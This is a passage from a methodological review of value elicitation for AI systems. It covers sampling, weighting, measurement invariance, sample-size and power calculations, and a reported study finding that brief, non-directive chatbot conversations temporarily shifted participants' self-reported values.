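A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as the six researchers who wrote the Axies lists. For a quota sample, researchers recruit volunteers until the numbers match the population on chosen characteristics. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so researchers can calculate how far the results may differ from the population by chance. Refusals make that calculation less reliable, but researchers can at least count them.

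Studies of value sets usually recruit by quota and call the sample representative. Klingefjord and colleagues matched their sample to the population on age, sex and political affiliation, but a sample matched this way can still contain too few religious people, rural people or people who dislike online surveys. Collective Constitutional AI matched its sample on age, gender, income and geography, but could not match on race because the recruitment company did not track it. It also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after such participants caused problems with the data in pilots. It reports that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it at the time. The constitution may therefore omit the views of many people who had not been following AI but whom it will affect.

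Weighting can correct some imbalances. Suppose 40% of a country's adults regularly attend worship, but only 20% of a 500-person sample do. If 60% of attenders and 20% of other people want a chatbot to mention faith, then 36% of all adults want this, but the unweighted sample will give 28%. Counting each attender as two people and everyone else as 0.75 of a person corrects the estimate to 36%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the weighted sample is only as informative as an unweighted sample of 500² / (100 × 2² + 400 × 0.75²) = 400 people.

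The correction works only if the attenders who join online panels have the same views as those who don't. Researchers must also know which characteristic matters and how common it is in the population. Weighting also cannot add a value that nobody in the sample mentioned. To find as many values as possible, researchers should recruit more members of small groups than their share of the population. They can then use weights, or a separate probability sample, to estimate how widely people hold each value.

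### What wider recruitment changes

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains ratings of chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries. It includes many people whom earlier datasets left out, but ratings don't necessarily reveal values. Yao and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons participants gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with a reply's values, whereas 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. Some participants may have cared about values without saying so. Still, the share was no more than 15.5% in any quarter of the data, even where the two replies expressed very different values. A developer who trains a model on such ratings will learn what people in many countries find helpful, but perhaps not much about how their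 values differ.

For their own dataset, Yao and colleagues asked for values explicitly. They recruited more than 150 people in each of the four countries, screened them for long-standing ties to the culture, and sought a spread of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. They aimed to cover the variation within each culture rather than match national proportions exactly. They treated each full sample as the reference and measured how far other sources differed from it.

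Even a small random subsample from the target country was closer to the reference than another country's sample. This is strong evidence against using one Asian country to stand for another. A sample from a single demographic group, such as one age band, also represented the country less accurately than a random sample. On average, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 in their Schwartz scores, almost as much as the countries differed from each other (0.354).

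Part of the first figure may be noise, because subgroups are smaller than national samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the averages of two 30-person samples from populations with the same true mean would differ by about 0.16 through chance, compared with 0.07 for two 150-person samples. The two figures may therefore overstate differences within countries relative to those between countries. Repeating the comparison with equally large random samples from each group and country would show whether they do.

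Simulated participants did not solve the recruitment problem. Language models instructed to respond as members of each culture came closer to the human results than models without such instructions, but their responses varied too little. They generally matched adults under 45 better than older people. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians. A developer who used simulations to fill gaps in a sample would therefore get the least accurate results for the people most likely to be missing from it.

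### Does the question mean the same thing in each group?

Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Statisticians usually describe an answer to a questionnaire item as follows:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

An item's intercept is the expected answer when the value's strength is zero, and its loading is how much the answer rises with each unit of strength. Suppose a question about "customs" has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, but an intercept of 1.0 in one and 1.6 in the other because the second translation uses a warmer word. People who hold the value with a strength of 3 will answer 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 in the first country and 4.0 in the second. A researcher would mistake this 0.6 difference, caused by the translation, for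 a cultural difference.

Researchers check invariance in stages, testing first whether the same items belong together in every group, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether the intercepts are equal. Equal loadings are enough to compare how a value relates to something else, such as religious practice, across groups. Comparing average scores also requires equal intercepts. Subtracting each person's mean rating, as researchers do with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, doesn't correct a single mistranslated item. It also doesn't correct a habit of choosing the middle of the scale, which makes all of a person's priorities look weaker.

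Researchers often check a translation by having a second person translate it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. This catches obvious errors but can miss differences in tone. Researchers can also ask people in each group to explain an item in their own words, or randomly give bilingual participants one of the two versions and compare the answers.

Value sets drawn from written opinions need the same care, because meaning can be lost before anyone extracts a value. In the Axies study, software translated the Dutch opinions into English because some annotators were not fluent in Dutch. A group of Dutch speakers could repeat the process with the original opinions. If their list contained values that both English-based lists lacked, translation would be one possible reason, and the researchers could check this by rereading the opinions those values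 came from.

### An accurate description and a fair process

The accuracy of a shared value set and the fairness of the process that produced it need separate measures. A value set can describe a group accurately even though its members had no say in it, as a good opinion poll does, and one chosen by equal vote can still describe them badly. Huang, Liao and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair. On this view, people who dislike the outcome may still accept it if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

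To check accuracy, researchers can use the coverage test, measure acceptance by subgroup among new participants, and predict each subgroup's judgements on new cases, as the CoVal study did with its new raters. They also have to specify whether the set should describe what people personally value or what they believe their community expects. Yao and colleagues asked the same people about both, and the resulting profiles were similar but not identical. For example, a person may think that adult children owe their parents little but know that most neighbours disagree. If an interviewer asks only what is "important here", it will be unclear which view the answer describes.

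The crucial answers about fairness come from people who did not get what they wanted and from nonparticipants. When participants in the 2024 moral graph study said that their card had ended up in a fair position, they were judging a process in which they had just had a say. Researchers should also ask outsiders whether people like them had a real chance to influence the result, whether they would accept it as the basis for a public chatbot, and whether they would say the same if the other side had won.

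An experiment can separate the effect of the process that produced a value set from the effect of its content. Researchers randomly assign each participant one of two value sets to read, and also randomize whether participants are told that it came from a public vote or from a company's staff. Each set should really have been produced both ways, so that nobody has to be deceived. Suppose that among people who dislike a set's content, 45% would accept it as the basis for a public chatbot if it came from a vote, but only 25% if it came from the company. The vote would then have raised acceptance in this group by 20 percentage points. If the two figures were equal, the vote would not have made these people more willing to accept the set.

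## What should be compared, and how many participants does it take?

The number of participants needed depends on the claim. Suppose 600 people take part in the experiment on fairness, in which half read that a value set came from a public vote and half that it came from a company's staff. Researchers can estimate the overall share who would accept the set, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Testing whether a vote makes the set more acceptable to people who dislike its content is harder. If the vote raises their acceptance from 25% to 45%, researchers need almost 90 such people in each group to detect the effect. A sample of 600 is only just enough for this if three in ten participants dislike the set. Showing that the vote has this effect on one party's supporters and none on the other's would take about four times as many people.

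The sample sizes here are based on the conventional statistical power of 80%, which means a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. They are also based on the conventional 5% risk of a false positive if there is no effect.

### Estimating a share

The simplest claim is that a certain share of people endorse their value set. If a share *p* of *n* people say yes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In the 2024 moral graph study, 89% of 500 participants felt well represented, which gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, where it is about 1/√*n*. It is then 10 points with 100 people and 5 with 400, so halving the margin takes four times as many people.

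Results from small samples can be almost uninformative. In the month-long chatbot study, 13 of 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. The true share among such people could have been anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so it is unclear whether a majority would agree. That range accounts only for chance. If volunteers differ from the public or participants say yes out of politeness, a larger sample will narrow the range without removing the bias.

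Estimating a correlation precisely takes a larger sample than many researchers expect. If 50 people repeat an elicitation and their two scores correlate at 0.75, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.85, which includes both mediocre and good reliability. With 200 people, the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.81.

### Two methods in separate groups

To compare two elicitation methods, researchers can randomly assign each participant to one of them and compare the average scores. The required number depends on the effect size *d*, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A result is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of results to clear that threshold, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it,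 or 2.8 in all. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives a rule that is easy to remember:

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

This comes to 64 people per group for *d* = 0.5, about 175 for 0.3 and about 394 for 0.2. With 25 per group, close to the group sizes in the GATE experiments, a study is likely to detect only differences of about 0.8 or larger.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose the true difference between two methods is 0.3 standard deviations and each group has 25 people. The study has roughly an 18% chance of finding a significant difference in the right direction, and the observed difference must be at least 0.57 standard deviations to be significant. Anyone who reads only the significant results will therefore think the better method's advantage is about twice as large as it is.

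Researchers have to choose *d* before they know the true effect size. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) recommends 0.4 for psychologists who have no better evidence, because it is about the average effect in large replication projects and meta-analyses. At that size, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group 61% of the time. But 0.4 may be too optimistic. Brysbaert also cites a project that repeated 28 published studies and found an average effect of 0.15, compared with 0.6 in the original studies.

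A good way to choose a sample size is to start with the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a two-hour interview is worth its cost only when it beats a questionnaire by at least half a standard deviation, 64 people per group are enough. A developer choosing between two versions of an interviewer's instructions that cost the same to run might care about a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which requires 1,600 people per group.

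### When each person tries both methods

People differ in how generously they rate things. If everyone tries both methods, researchers can compare each person's two scores, and these differences cancel out. This helps more when *r*, the correlation between the two scores, is higher. The total number of people needed is then about 16 × (1 − *r*) / *d*², plus one or two in small samples.

| Difference between methods (*d*) | Separate groups: people in each | Everyone tries both, *r* = 0.5: people in total | Everyone tries both, *r* = 0.8: people in total |
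|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | 199 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 90 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 52 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 34 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 15 | 8 |

For *d* = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between scores in the two conditions, a study needs 90 participants if everyone completes both conditions, and 350 if each condition has a separate group. Power calculators can exaggerate this advantage when users enter the wrong effect size. Some take an effect size and a correlation, then adjust the effect size for the correlation. Brysbaert shows that entering 0.4 and a correlation of 0.95 gives a sample size of 8. That is correct if 0.4 is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the raw scores. But many users mean the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's difference scores, which already accounts for the correlation, and they need 52 participants.

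The correlation between participants' two ratings can be negative. In one dataset that Brysbaert reanalysed, people who rated pleasant pictures very positively also rated unpleasant ones very negatively, and the two ratings correlated at −0.85. The same could happen when participants rate their own value set and a reversed one, since those who read most carefully may give the first a 5 and the second a 1. Researchers should estimate the correlation from similar ratings rather than assume a favourable value.

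The drawback of having people try both methods is carry-over, the effect of the first method on their responses to the second. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes telling a chatbot about their faith will fill in a values questionnaire differently. *A Guide to Evaluating the Experience of Media and Arts Technology* (2023) also warns that longer sessions make participants bored and tired.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which a random half of participants start with method A and the other half with method B. This removes the effect of order as long as each method affects the other equally. Suppose participants rate the interview 5.0 out of 7 when it comes first, and the questionnaire 4.5 when it comes first. If each method gains 0.2 points when it comes second, the averages are 5.1 and 4.6, and the difference is still 0.5. But if the interview helps people think, the questionnaire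 might gain 0.4 points when it comes second, while the interview gains only 0.1. The averages are then 5.05 and 4.70, and the difference shrinks to 0.35.

Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first method each person tried, but with 90 people that leaves 45 in each group, enough to detect only differences of about 0.6 or more. Separate groups are therefore safer when the methods themselves make people reflect. Each participant can still rate several texts or replies, because reading a foil changes a person less than a long interview does. Software baselines need no extra participants, since researchers can score every set of predictions against the same judgements.

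### Yes-or-no answers and forced choices

In the invented foil test, 19% of participants endorsed only their own value set and 5% endorsed only the stranger's. Detecting that 14-point difference takes about 95 people if everyone judges both texts, or about 235 if separate groups judge one each. Confirming the five-point advantage over a generic text takes about 780 people if a quarter of them endorse only one of the two texts, so the result from 200 would have been inconclusive.

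The 23 pupils in the study of personalised science texts picked their own profile out of two 61% of the time. If that is the true rate, a study needs about 160 participants to show that people do better than chance. If people choose from four options and succeed 40% of the time, about 70 participants are enough.

A test that includes irrelevant requests needs many more choices to detect a preference. In the earlier example of replies guided by a value set, detecting the overall preference of 55% takes about 780 independent choices, while detecting the 70% preference on requests that involve a conflict of values takes 47. A quarter of requests involve such a conflict, so researchers can find those 47 by sorting through about 190 requests.

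### Cases count as well as people

Asking each participant for more judgements seems a cheap way to enlarge a study. But judgements from one person resemble one another, so each adds less than a judgement from somebody new. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance: it is the correlation between two scores from the same person. If each person judges *m* cases, the design effect shows how much the resemblance inflates the variance of an average:

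design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

If 100 people judge 20 cases each and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 2,000 judgements are as informative as one judgement each from 690 people (2,000 / 2.9). Doubling the cases per person to 40 raises that number to only 816, while doubling the number of people raises it to 1,379. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, which compares the traditions of several branches of psychology, also concludes that adding people gives the greatest power.

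The same calculation shows how many participants a study needs to confirm the four-point gain in prediction from the earlier example. There, the value set was right and the majority answer wrong in 18 of 200 judgements, and the reverse was true in 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. If the same percentages hold in a larger study, researchers need about 684 independent judgements to detect the difference, so 100 people with 20 cases each would be just enough.

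That conclusion applies only to the 20 cases in the study. Researchers usually want to know how a method performs on cases in general, and the cases they use are a sample, just as the participants are. A method might help a great deal with questions about religion and not at all with questions about homework. Adding participants can't show how the method performs on cases outside the study.

Suppose participants rate two replies to each request, one guided by their own value set and one by a stranger's. Each difference in ratings has four parts:

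difference = average advantage + the person's deviation + the case's deviation + noise

Let the average advantage be 0.3 points. Suppose the advantage varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 from person to person and 0.5 from case to case, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. If everyone judges every case, the standard error of the estimated advantage is the square root of

0.6² / people + 0.5² / cases + 1.5² / (people × cases)

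Adding participants shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. With three cases, the standard error therefore cannot fall below 0.5 / √3 = 0.29, which is nearly as large as the advantage.

| Design | Ratings of pairs | Standard error | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, the same 3 cases | 1,500 | 0.29 | 10% |
| 100 people, the same 15 cases | 1,500 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 50 people, the same 30 cases | 1,500 | 0.13 | 60% |
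| 100 people, the same 40 cases | 4,000 | 0.10 | 83% |
| 100 people, 15 cases each from a pool of 300 | 1,500 | 0.08 | 97% |

Under these assumptions, no number of participants gives 80% power with fewer than 24 cases. The design in the last row is the most useful in practice. Each person does as much work as in the second row, but the study covers 20 times as many cases because each case goes to only five people. A language model can draft that many cases cheaply, although people should check that they are realistic and differ from one another.

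If researchers ignore the variation between cases, average each person's three ratings and run an ordinary test on the 500 averages, the standard error will appear to be only 0.05. Even if neither reply is better on average across all possible cases, the two will differ on the three cases the researchers happened to pick, and the test will show a significant difference about three times out of four. That difference may be real for those three cases, but it isn't reliable evidence about others. Klingefjord and colleagues had 500 participants and three questions, so their results are precise for those questions but weak evidence about the rest of what people ask a chatbot.

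### Planning by simulation

Formulas become unwieldy when some participants skip cases, answers are yes or no, or different people see different cases. Simulation handles all of this:

1. Write down the statistical model for the final analysis, including random effects, the terms that let the advantage vary from person to person and from case to case.
2. Choose the smallest advantage that matters and plausible amounts of variation, taken from earlier data where possible.
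3. Have a computer invent the answers of, say, 100 people to 15 cases each, using those values.
4. Analyse the invented data exactly as planned and note whether the advantage is significant.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Change the number of people, the number of cases or the way cases are assigned, until the power is high enough at a cost the project can bear.

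With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80% is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers should also run the simulation with no advantage. If clearly more than 5% of results are then significant, the analysis produces too many false positives and needs to change before anyone collects data. Step 2 is the weak point because few studies of value sets report how much results vary between cases. Running the simulation with twice the expected variation shows how much the plan depends on that guess.

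### Finding rare values

To test whether a shared value set is complete, researchers have to find values they don't yet know about. If 5% of people hold a value, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen people hold it is 0.95 to the power *n*, so 59 interviews give a 95% chance of finding the value at least once. For a value held by 1% of people, the same chance requires 299 interviews. Researchers need more interviews to find several values than to find one. For a 95% chance of finding all of ten unrelated values, each held by 5% of people, they need 103.

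The calculation also assumes that everyone who holds the value mentions it. If only half do, the number of interviews needed rises from 59 to 119. Targeted recruitment can reduce the number. Suppose 1% of the population holds a value, but 20% of one religious community does. Fourteen interviews in that community give the same 95% chance of hearing the value as 299 in the general population.

Interview studies rarely set their size this way. Many continue until saturation, the point at which no new relevant information emerges. Caine (2016) notes in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* that researchers can't predict when they will reach saturation and find it difficult to prove that they have. The paper surveys work from the main conference on human–computer interaction, where interview studies in 2014 averaged 16 participants in person and 15 remotely. A study with 16 participants is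 almost certain to include someone who holds a value that 30% of people hold, but the chance falls to 56% for a value held by 5% and to 15% for one held by 1%.

*A Guide to Evaluating the Experience of Media and Arts Technology* gives a rule of thumb for usability research that 15 participants will reveal all the usability problems in a design, or as few as five if researchers test repeatedly. This may work for a badly placed button that confuses a third of users, but it does not carry over to the values of small minorities, whom a shared value set is most likely to leave out.

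Three interviews in a row without a new value are weak evidence of saturation, because a value held by 5% of people will be absent from all three 86% of the time. A better indicator is the number of values that only one person has mentioned. If 60 interviews took place in random order, a value mentioned in only one of them had a 1 in 60 chance of first appearing in the last interview. With six such values, the last interview would have added 6 / 60 = 0.1 new values on average, so researchers can expect about one more for every ten further interviews.

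### Is a cheaper method good enough?

A developer may only need a method that is nearly as good as the best one and much cheaper. Finding no significant difference between a short questionnaire and a long interview does not show that the questionnaire is just as good, though researchers often conclude that it does. A study with 25 people per group will usually miss a substantial difference, so a cheap method can look adequate in a small study even when it is substantially worse.

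A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the margin is 0.2 standard deviations and each group has 310 people. If the questionnaire scores 0.05 lower, the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.18 lower to 0.08 higher. The questionnaire passes because 0.18 is within the margin.

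If the two methods are equally good, a study with 310 people per group has an 80% chance of passing. If the questionnaire is worse by 0.1, which is still within the margin, the study needs about 1,240 per group for the same chance. Showing that two methods are equivalent, with neither better by more than 0.2, takes more people than showing that one is not inferior. Brysbaert puts the number at 430 per group, or 215 people who try both.

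The margin must be smaller than the expensive method's advantage over having no method. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on interviews were nine points more accurate than those based on demographics. With a margin of ten points, demographics alone would count as an acceptable substitute for the interview. With a margin of three points, any method that passes keeps at least two thirds of the accuracy the interview added.

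### Subgroups and several outcomes

Testing whether a method works better for one group than another takes many more participants than testing whether it works overall. Splitting a sample in half doubles the variance of the estimated effect in each half, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the overall effect, and detecting a subgroup difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. Brysbaert gives the same factor for an effect that is present under one condition but not another. If 200 people are enough to detect an overall effect of 0.4, it takes 800 to detect a difference of 0.4 between two subgroups, and 3,200 to detect a difference of 0.2.

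Most studies can't recruit enough people to do this for every demographic group. They can instead estimate the share of each subgroup that accepts the value set, which takes about 80 people per subgroup for a margin of error of 10 percentage points if the true share is 70%. They should not claim that two subgroups differ merely because the result is significant in one and not the other.

Measuring many outcomes raises the risk of a false positive. If a method has no effect and researchers test five unrelated outcomes at the 5% threshold, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. They can lower the threshold to 1% for each outcome, but detecting an effect of 0.3 then takes about 260 participants per group instead of 175. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one primary outcome in advance and using the others to suggest questions for later studies.

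Running several tests in one experiment can also hide a lack of power. Brysbaert describes a simulation of experiments with two factors and ten people in each group, in which all three effects were real and of medium size. At least one effect was significant 71% of the time, but all three were significant only 4% of the time. Most experiments therefore produced a significant result but missed at least one real effect, and the effects they detected varied from one experiment to the next.

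Requiring a method to pass every test makes it more likely that a good method will fail. Suppose researchers will recommend a method only if people recognise their value sets, the sets predict new judgements and the resulting replies are better. They don't need to correct for false positives, because one lucky result isn't enough for a recommendation. But if the three tests are independent and each has 80% power, a method that is good enough on all three will pass them all only 51% of the time. Raising overall power to 80% requires about 93% power on each test, which takes about 50% more participants.

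### Dropout and pilot studies

All these numbers refer to people who finish and give usable answers. If a study needs 90 people in a second session and 28% drop out after the first, as in the interview study by Park and colleagues, it must start with 125. In the larger kidney study, only 29% of recruits gave enough valid answers. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 315 people to end up with 90.

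Recruiting more people to make up for dropouts restores precision but doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. If 95% of participants finish a short questionnaire and 70% finish a long interview, those who finish the interview may be the ones who enjoyed it, which would make the interview look better than it is. Researchers should report how many people started in each group and check whether the conclusion still holds if everyone who gave up is counted as dissatisfied.

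Pilot studies are good for finding confusing questions and measuring how long people take, but they are a poor way to estimate an effect. Suppose 20 people try both methods in a pilot and the difference between their scores averages 0.5 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.97, so the main study might need anywhere from about a dozen people to several thousand. Brysbaert illustrates this with published comparisons of vocabulary in old and young adults. The larger studies show that older people know more words, but studies with about 20 participants produced effects from −1.5 to 2.5.

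Researchers in human–computer interaction also use the term "pilot study" loosely. According to *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026), they rarely explain what a pilot is for, while other fields have formal frameworks and reporting checklists that distinguish pilot studies from feasibility studies. Researchers who report a pilot should therefore say what they changed because of it. They should also exclude pilot participants from the main results, since those participants did not use the final method.

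### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. It matters because researchers make many small decisions, often without noticing, that can each change a result. Brysbaert cites work showing that flexible analysis can raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to more than 30%. If researchers test after each fifth of the sample and stop as soon as the result is significant, the risk rises from 5% to about 14%.

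The plan for a value-elicitation study should state the claim, the primary outcome, the number of people and cases, the reason for those numbers, and the rules for excluding participants. It also has to specify in advance the version of the language model, its instructions, the procedure for choosing foils and the way software matches or merges values, none of which ordinary psychology experiments have. Otherwise, researchers could try ten versions of the instructions on the test judgements and report only the best one. They can still explore the data afterwards as long as they say which analyses they had planned.

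Preregistration lets readers see whether the researchers changed their research question after seeing the results, but it doesn't correct a bad design. For example, preregistering a study with three scenarios doesn't make its results more general.

### Why custom is a poor reason

Many researchers choose a sample size because similar studies used it. Caine examined all 465 papers from the 2014 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, which reported 606 user studies. The most common sample size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies that reported a size had fewer than 30 participants. In-person experiments averaged 17 people when everyone tried every condition and 26 when different people tried each one. Online experiments were roughly ten times as large.

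Sample sizes have probably grown since then. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025, *Small, Medium, Large?*) used a language model to extract statistics from papers at the same conference between 2019 and 2023. Among papers that reported usable effect sizes, the median sample was 50 for comparisons between groups and 28.5 for comparisons within persons. With 50 people split into two equal groups, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Published effects in the field are often large, but Ortloff and colleagues warn that small studies and selective publication have probably inflated them. They also cite an earlier review that found only 5 of 519 experimental papers at the conference had used power analysis.

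Usual sample sizes also vary between neighbouring topics. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) reports a median of 18 participants in studies of technology for disabled people, who can be hard to recruit. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025), which covers privacy research, reports a median of 390 for experiments. Researchers studying value sets could cite either figure as precedent, but they couldn't use it to determine how many participants their own claim requires.

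Papers still appeal to such norms. *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (2026), a study of how people read magnified documents, justifies its 24 participants as meeting the field's standards for behavioural studies. *A Guide to Evaluating the Experience of Media and Arts Technology* advises at least ten people per condition, which in separate groups is enough to detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. *Sample Size Justification*, a guide for quantitative researchers, includes rules of thumb among the reasons people give for a sample size. It also accepts an admission that they have no reason, which is more informative than citing a norm.

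Caine also defends small studies against reviewers who reject them automatically. No threshold separates valid samples from invalid ones, and each additional participant adds a little less than the one before. She underestimates the power in her own example of a low-powered study. She calculates that an experiment in which 17 people try both conditions has a power of 0.49 to detect a large effect, but 0.49 is the power to detect a medium effect of 0.5. For a large effect of 0.8, the power would be about 0.87.

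A small study can be the right choice when one clear case is enough to establish the point. For example, a month of chats with 20 people revealed that a model could mistake private embarrassment for concern about public image. Estimating how often this error happens would have taken many more people.

### Numbers for common claims

The figures below count people who finish the study. Those that involve a significance test assume 80% power.

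| Claim | Design | Assumptions | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated share of people endorse their value set | One group, one question | True share 89%, margin of 3 points | About 420 people |
| The value set is stable | Everyone repeats the procedure after two weeks | Correlation of 0.75, interval from 0.68 to 0.81 | 200 people |
| People recognise their own value set | Everyone judges their own and a stranger's without knowing which is which | 19% endorse only their own, 5% only the stranger's | About 95 people |
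| People can pick their own value set from four | Forced choice | 40% succeed, 25% by chance | About 70 people |
| It predicts new judgements better than the majority answer | Everyone judges the same 20 cases | Gain of 4 points, the two disagree on 14% of judgements, ICC of 0.1 | About 100 people, for those 20 cases only |
| It agrees with a questionnaire | Everyone completes both | True correlation of 0.2 | About 194 people |
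| One method is better than another | Separate groups | *d* = 0.3 | About 175 people per group |
| One method is better than another | Everyone tries both, in counterbalanced order | *d* = 0.3, correlation of 0.5 | About 90 people |
| Replies guided by it are better across many kinds of request | Each person rates 15 pairs from a pool of 300 | Advantage of 0.3 points, variation as in the example above | 100 people, for a power of 97% |
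| A cheaper method is good enough | Separate groups, non-inferiority test | No true difference, margin of 0.2 | About 310 people per group |
| It works better for one subgroup than another | Two methods, two subgroups of equal size | Effects differ by 0.4 | About 800 people in total |
| A shared value set has no gap of a given size | Open interviews with a random sample | 5% or 1% hold the value, and all of them mention it | 59 or 299 interviews, for a 95% chance of meeting it |

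## Can the elicitation process change or invent values?

An interview can produce the values that researchers then measure, and a larger sample does not correct this. The interview may change what a person thinks. For example, someone who cares mostly about family may give ambition more weight after answering ten questions about it. Or the person's views may stay the same, but the model that writes the value set may add an ambition they never had.

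If the interview changes a participant's value, the new value still passes most of the usual tests. The participant endorses it, picks it out from among foils and relies on it when judging new cases an hour later. Researchers can detect the change only by measuring the participant's values before the interview or long after it. An invented value may also pass the usual tests if it is plausible, but researchers can catch it by comparing the value set with what the participant said.

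### Is there a value to recover?

Saying that an interview changed a value assumes that the value already existed. Research on constructed preferences questions this assumption. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic present the view that people often form their preferences while answering, from whatever cues are at hand. The main evidence is preference reversals, in which two methods that should rank options the same way rank them in opposite orders. In the classic case, people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. In an earlier article, also titled *The construction of preference*, Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if each procedure produces a different order.

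*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies this research to the people who rate chatbot replies. It argues that people draw on whichever considerations are salient at the moment, and that a different question brings different considerations to mind. For example, people choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

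The problem is worse for some questions than for others. A lifelong churchgoer asked whether faith matters to them already has an answer, which a value set can record correctly or incorrectly. Few people already have an answer about how a chatbot should describe the weapons of the 6 January rioters. They have to work one out when asked, so the value set has no earlier answer to match. Researchers can then check only whether several reasonable procedures lead to the same result and whether the person stands by it later. For example, they can have people rank their values in one session and divide 100 points among them in another. If the two orders differ, the value set should record that the order is unsettled.

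*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if interaction constructs preferences, an AI system helps to generate the signals it is supposed to optimise. A developer who trains a chatbot on values that an earlier version helped people to form may partly be training it on its own tendencies.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Two of the researchers behind the stock experiment also tested whether a short conversation shifts people's values when the chatbot isn't instructed to shift them. In the preregistered study, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults read three real requests for advice and wrote a reply to each. All three requests set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, the person asking must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in their current city with a partner who likes living there. After each reply,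 participants rated 19 items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with different items each time.

The procedure differed between groups only at the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything, and did not mention any values in the instructions. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The researchers combined outputs from the same three models to make this text and showed it under the same "AI assistant" heading. This control separates the effect of conversation from that of reading AI-written text.

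The main outcome was personal focus, which the researchers calculated from four broad groups of Schwartz's values:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each group's weight is the number of items in it. Openness to change includes independence and novelty; self-enhancement includes achievement and power; conservation includes security and tradition; and self-transcendence includes caring and fairness. A score of zero means equal weight on the personal and social sides.

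All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the conversations, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). An effect of this size moves an average participant to about the 67th percentile of the original scores. The shift came mainly from self-enhancement. Participants' raw ratings of self-transcendence values hardly fell, but participants gave higher ratings overall, so those values fell relative to the others.

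By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the differences from the control group had narrowed to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was significant. About a third of this narrowing occurred because the control group also drifted towards personal focus, by 0.11 points, while the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The third phase took only about six minutes, so it is unclear whether the passage of time or the new subject ended the effect. A shift tied to the job offer might return when the person thinks about it again. With groups of 50, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.37 points, so it could have missed a smaller lasting effect.

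The experiment can't show which aspect of the conversations mattered. The chatbot groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second phase, and the extra thinking may explain part of the shift. The chatbots also discussed a stranger's problem rather than interviewing participants about their own values. A personal interview may sway people less, if they hold firmer views about their own lives, or it may sway them more. Still, Rahman and colleagues sensibly conclude that a value profile taken right after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind.

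### Why an earlier check found nothing

Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the GATE experiments and reported none. They worried that a model might change people in ways that make them easier to predict, which would inflate the method's accuracy on held-out judgements. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among participants whom GPT-4 had questioned with the share among those who had written a paragraph unaided. The two shares were generally close.

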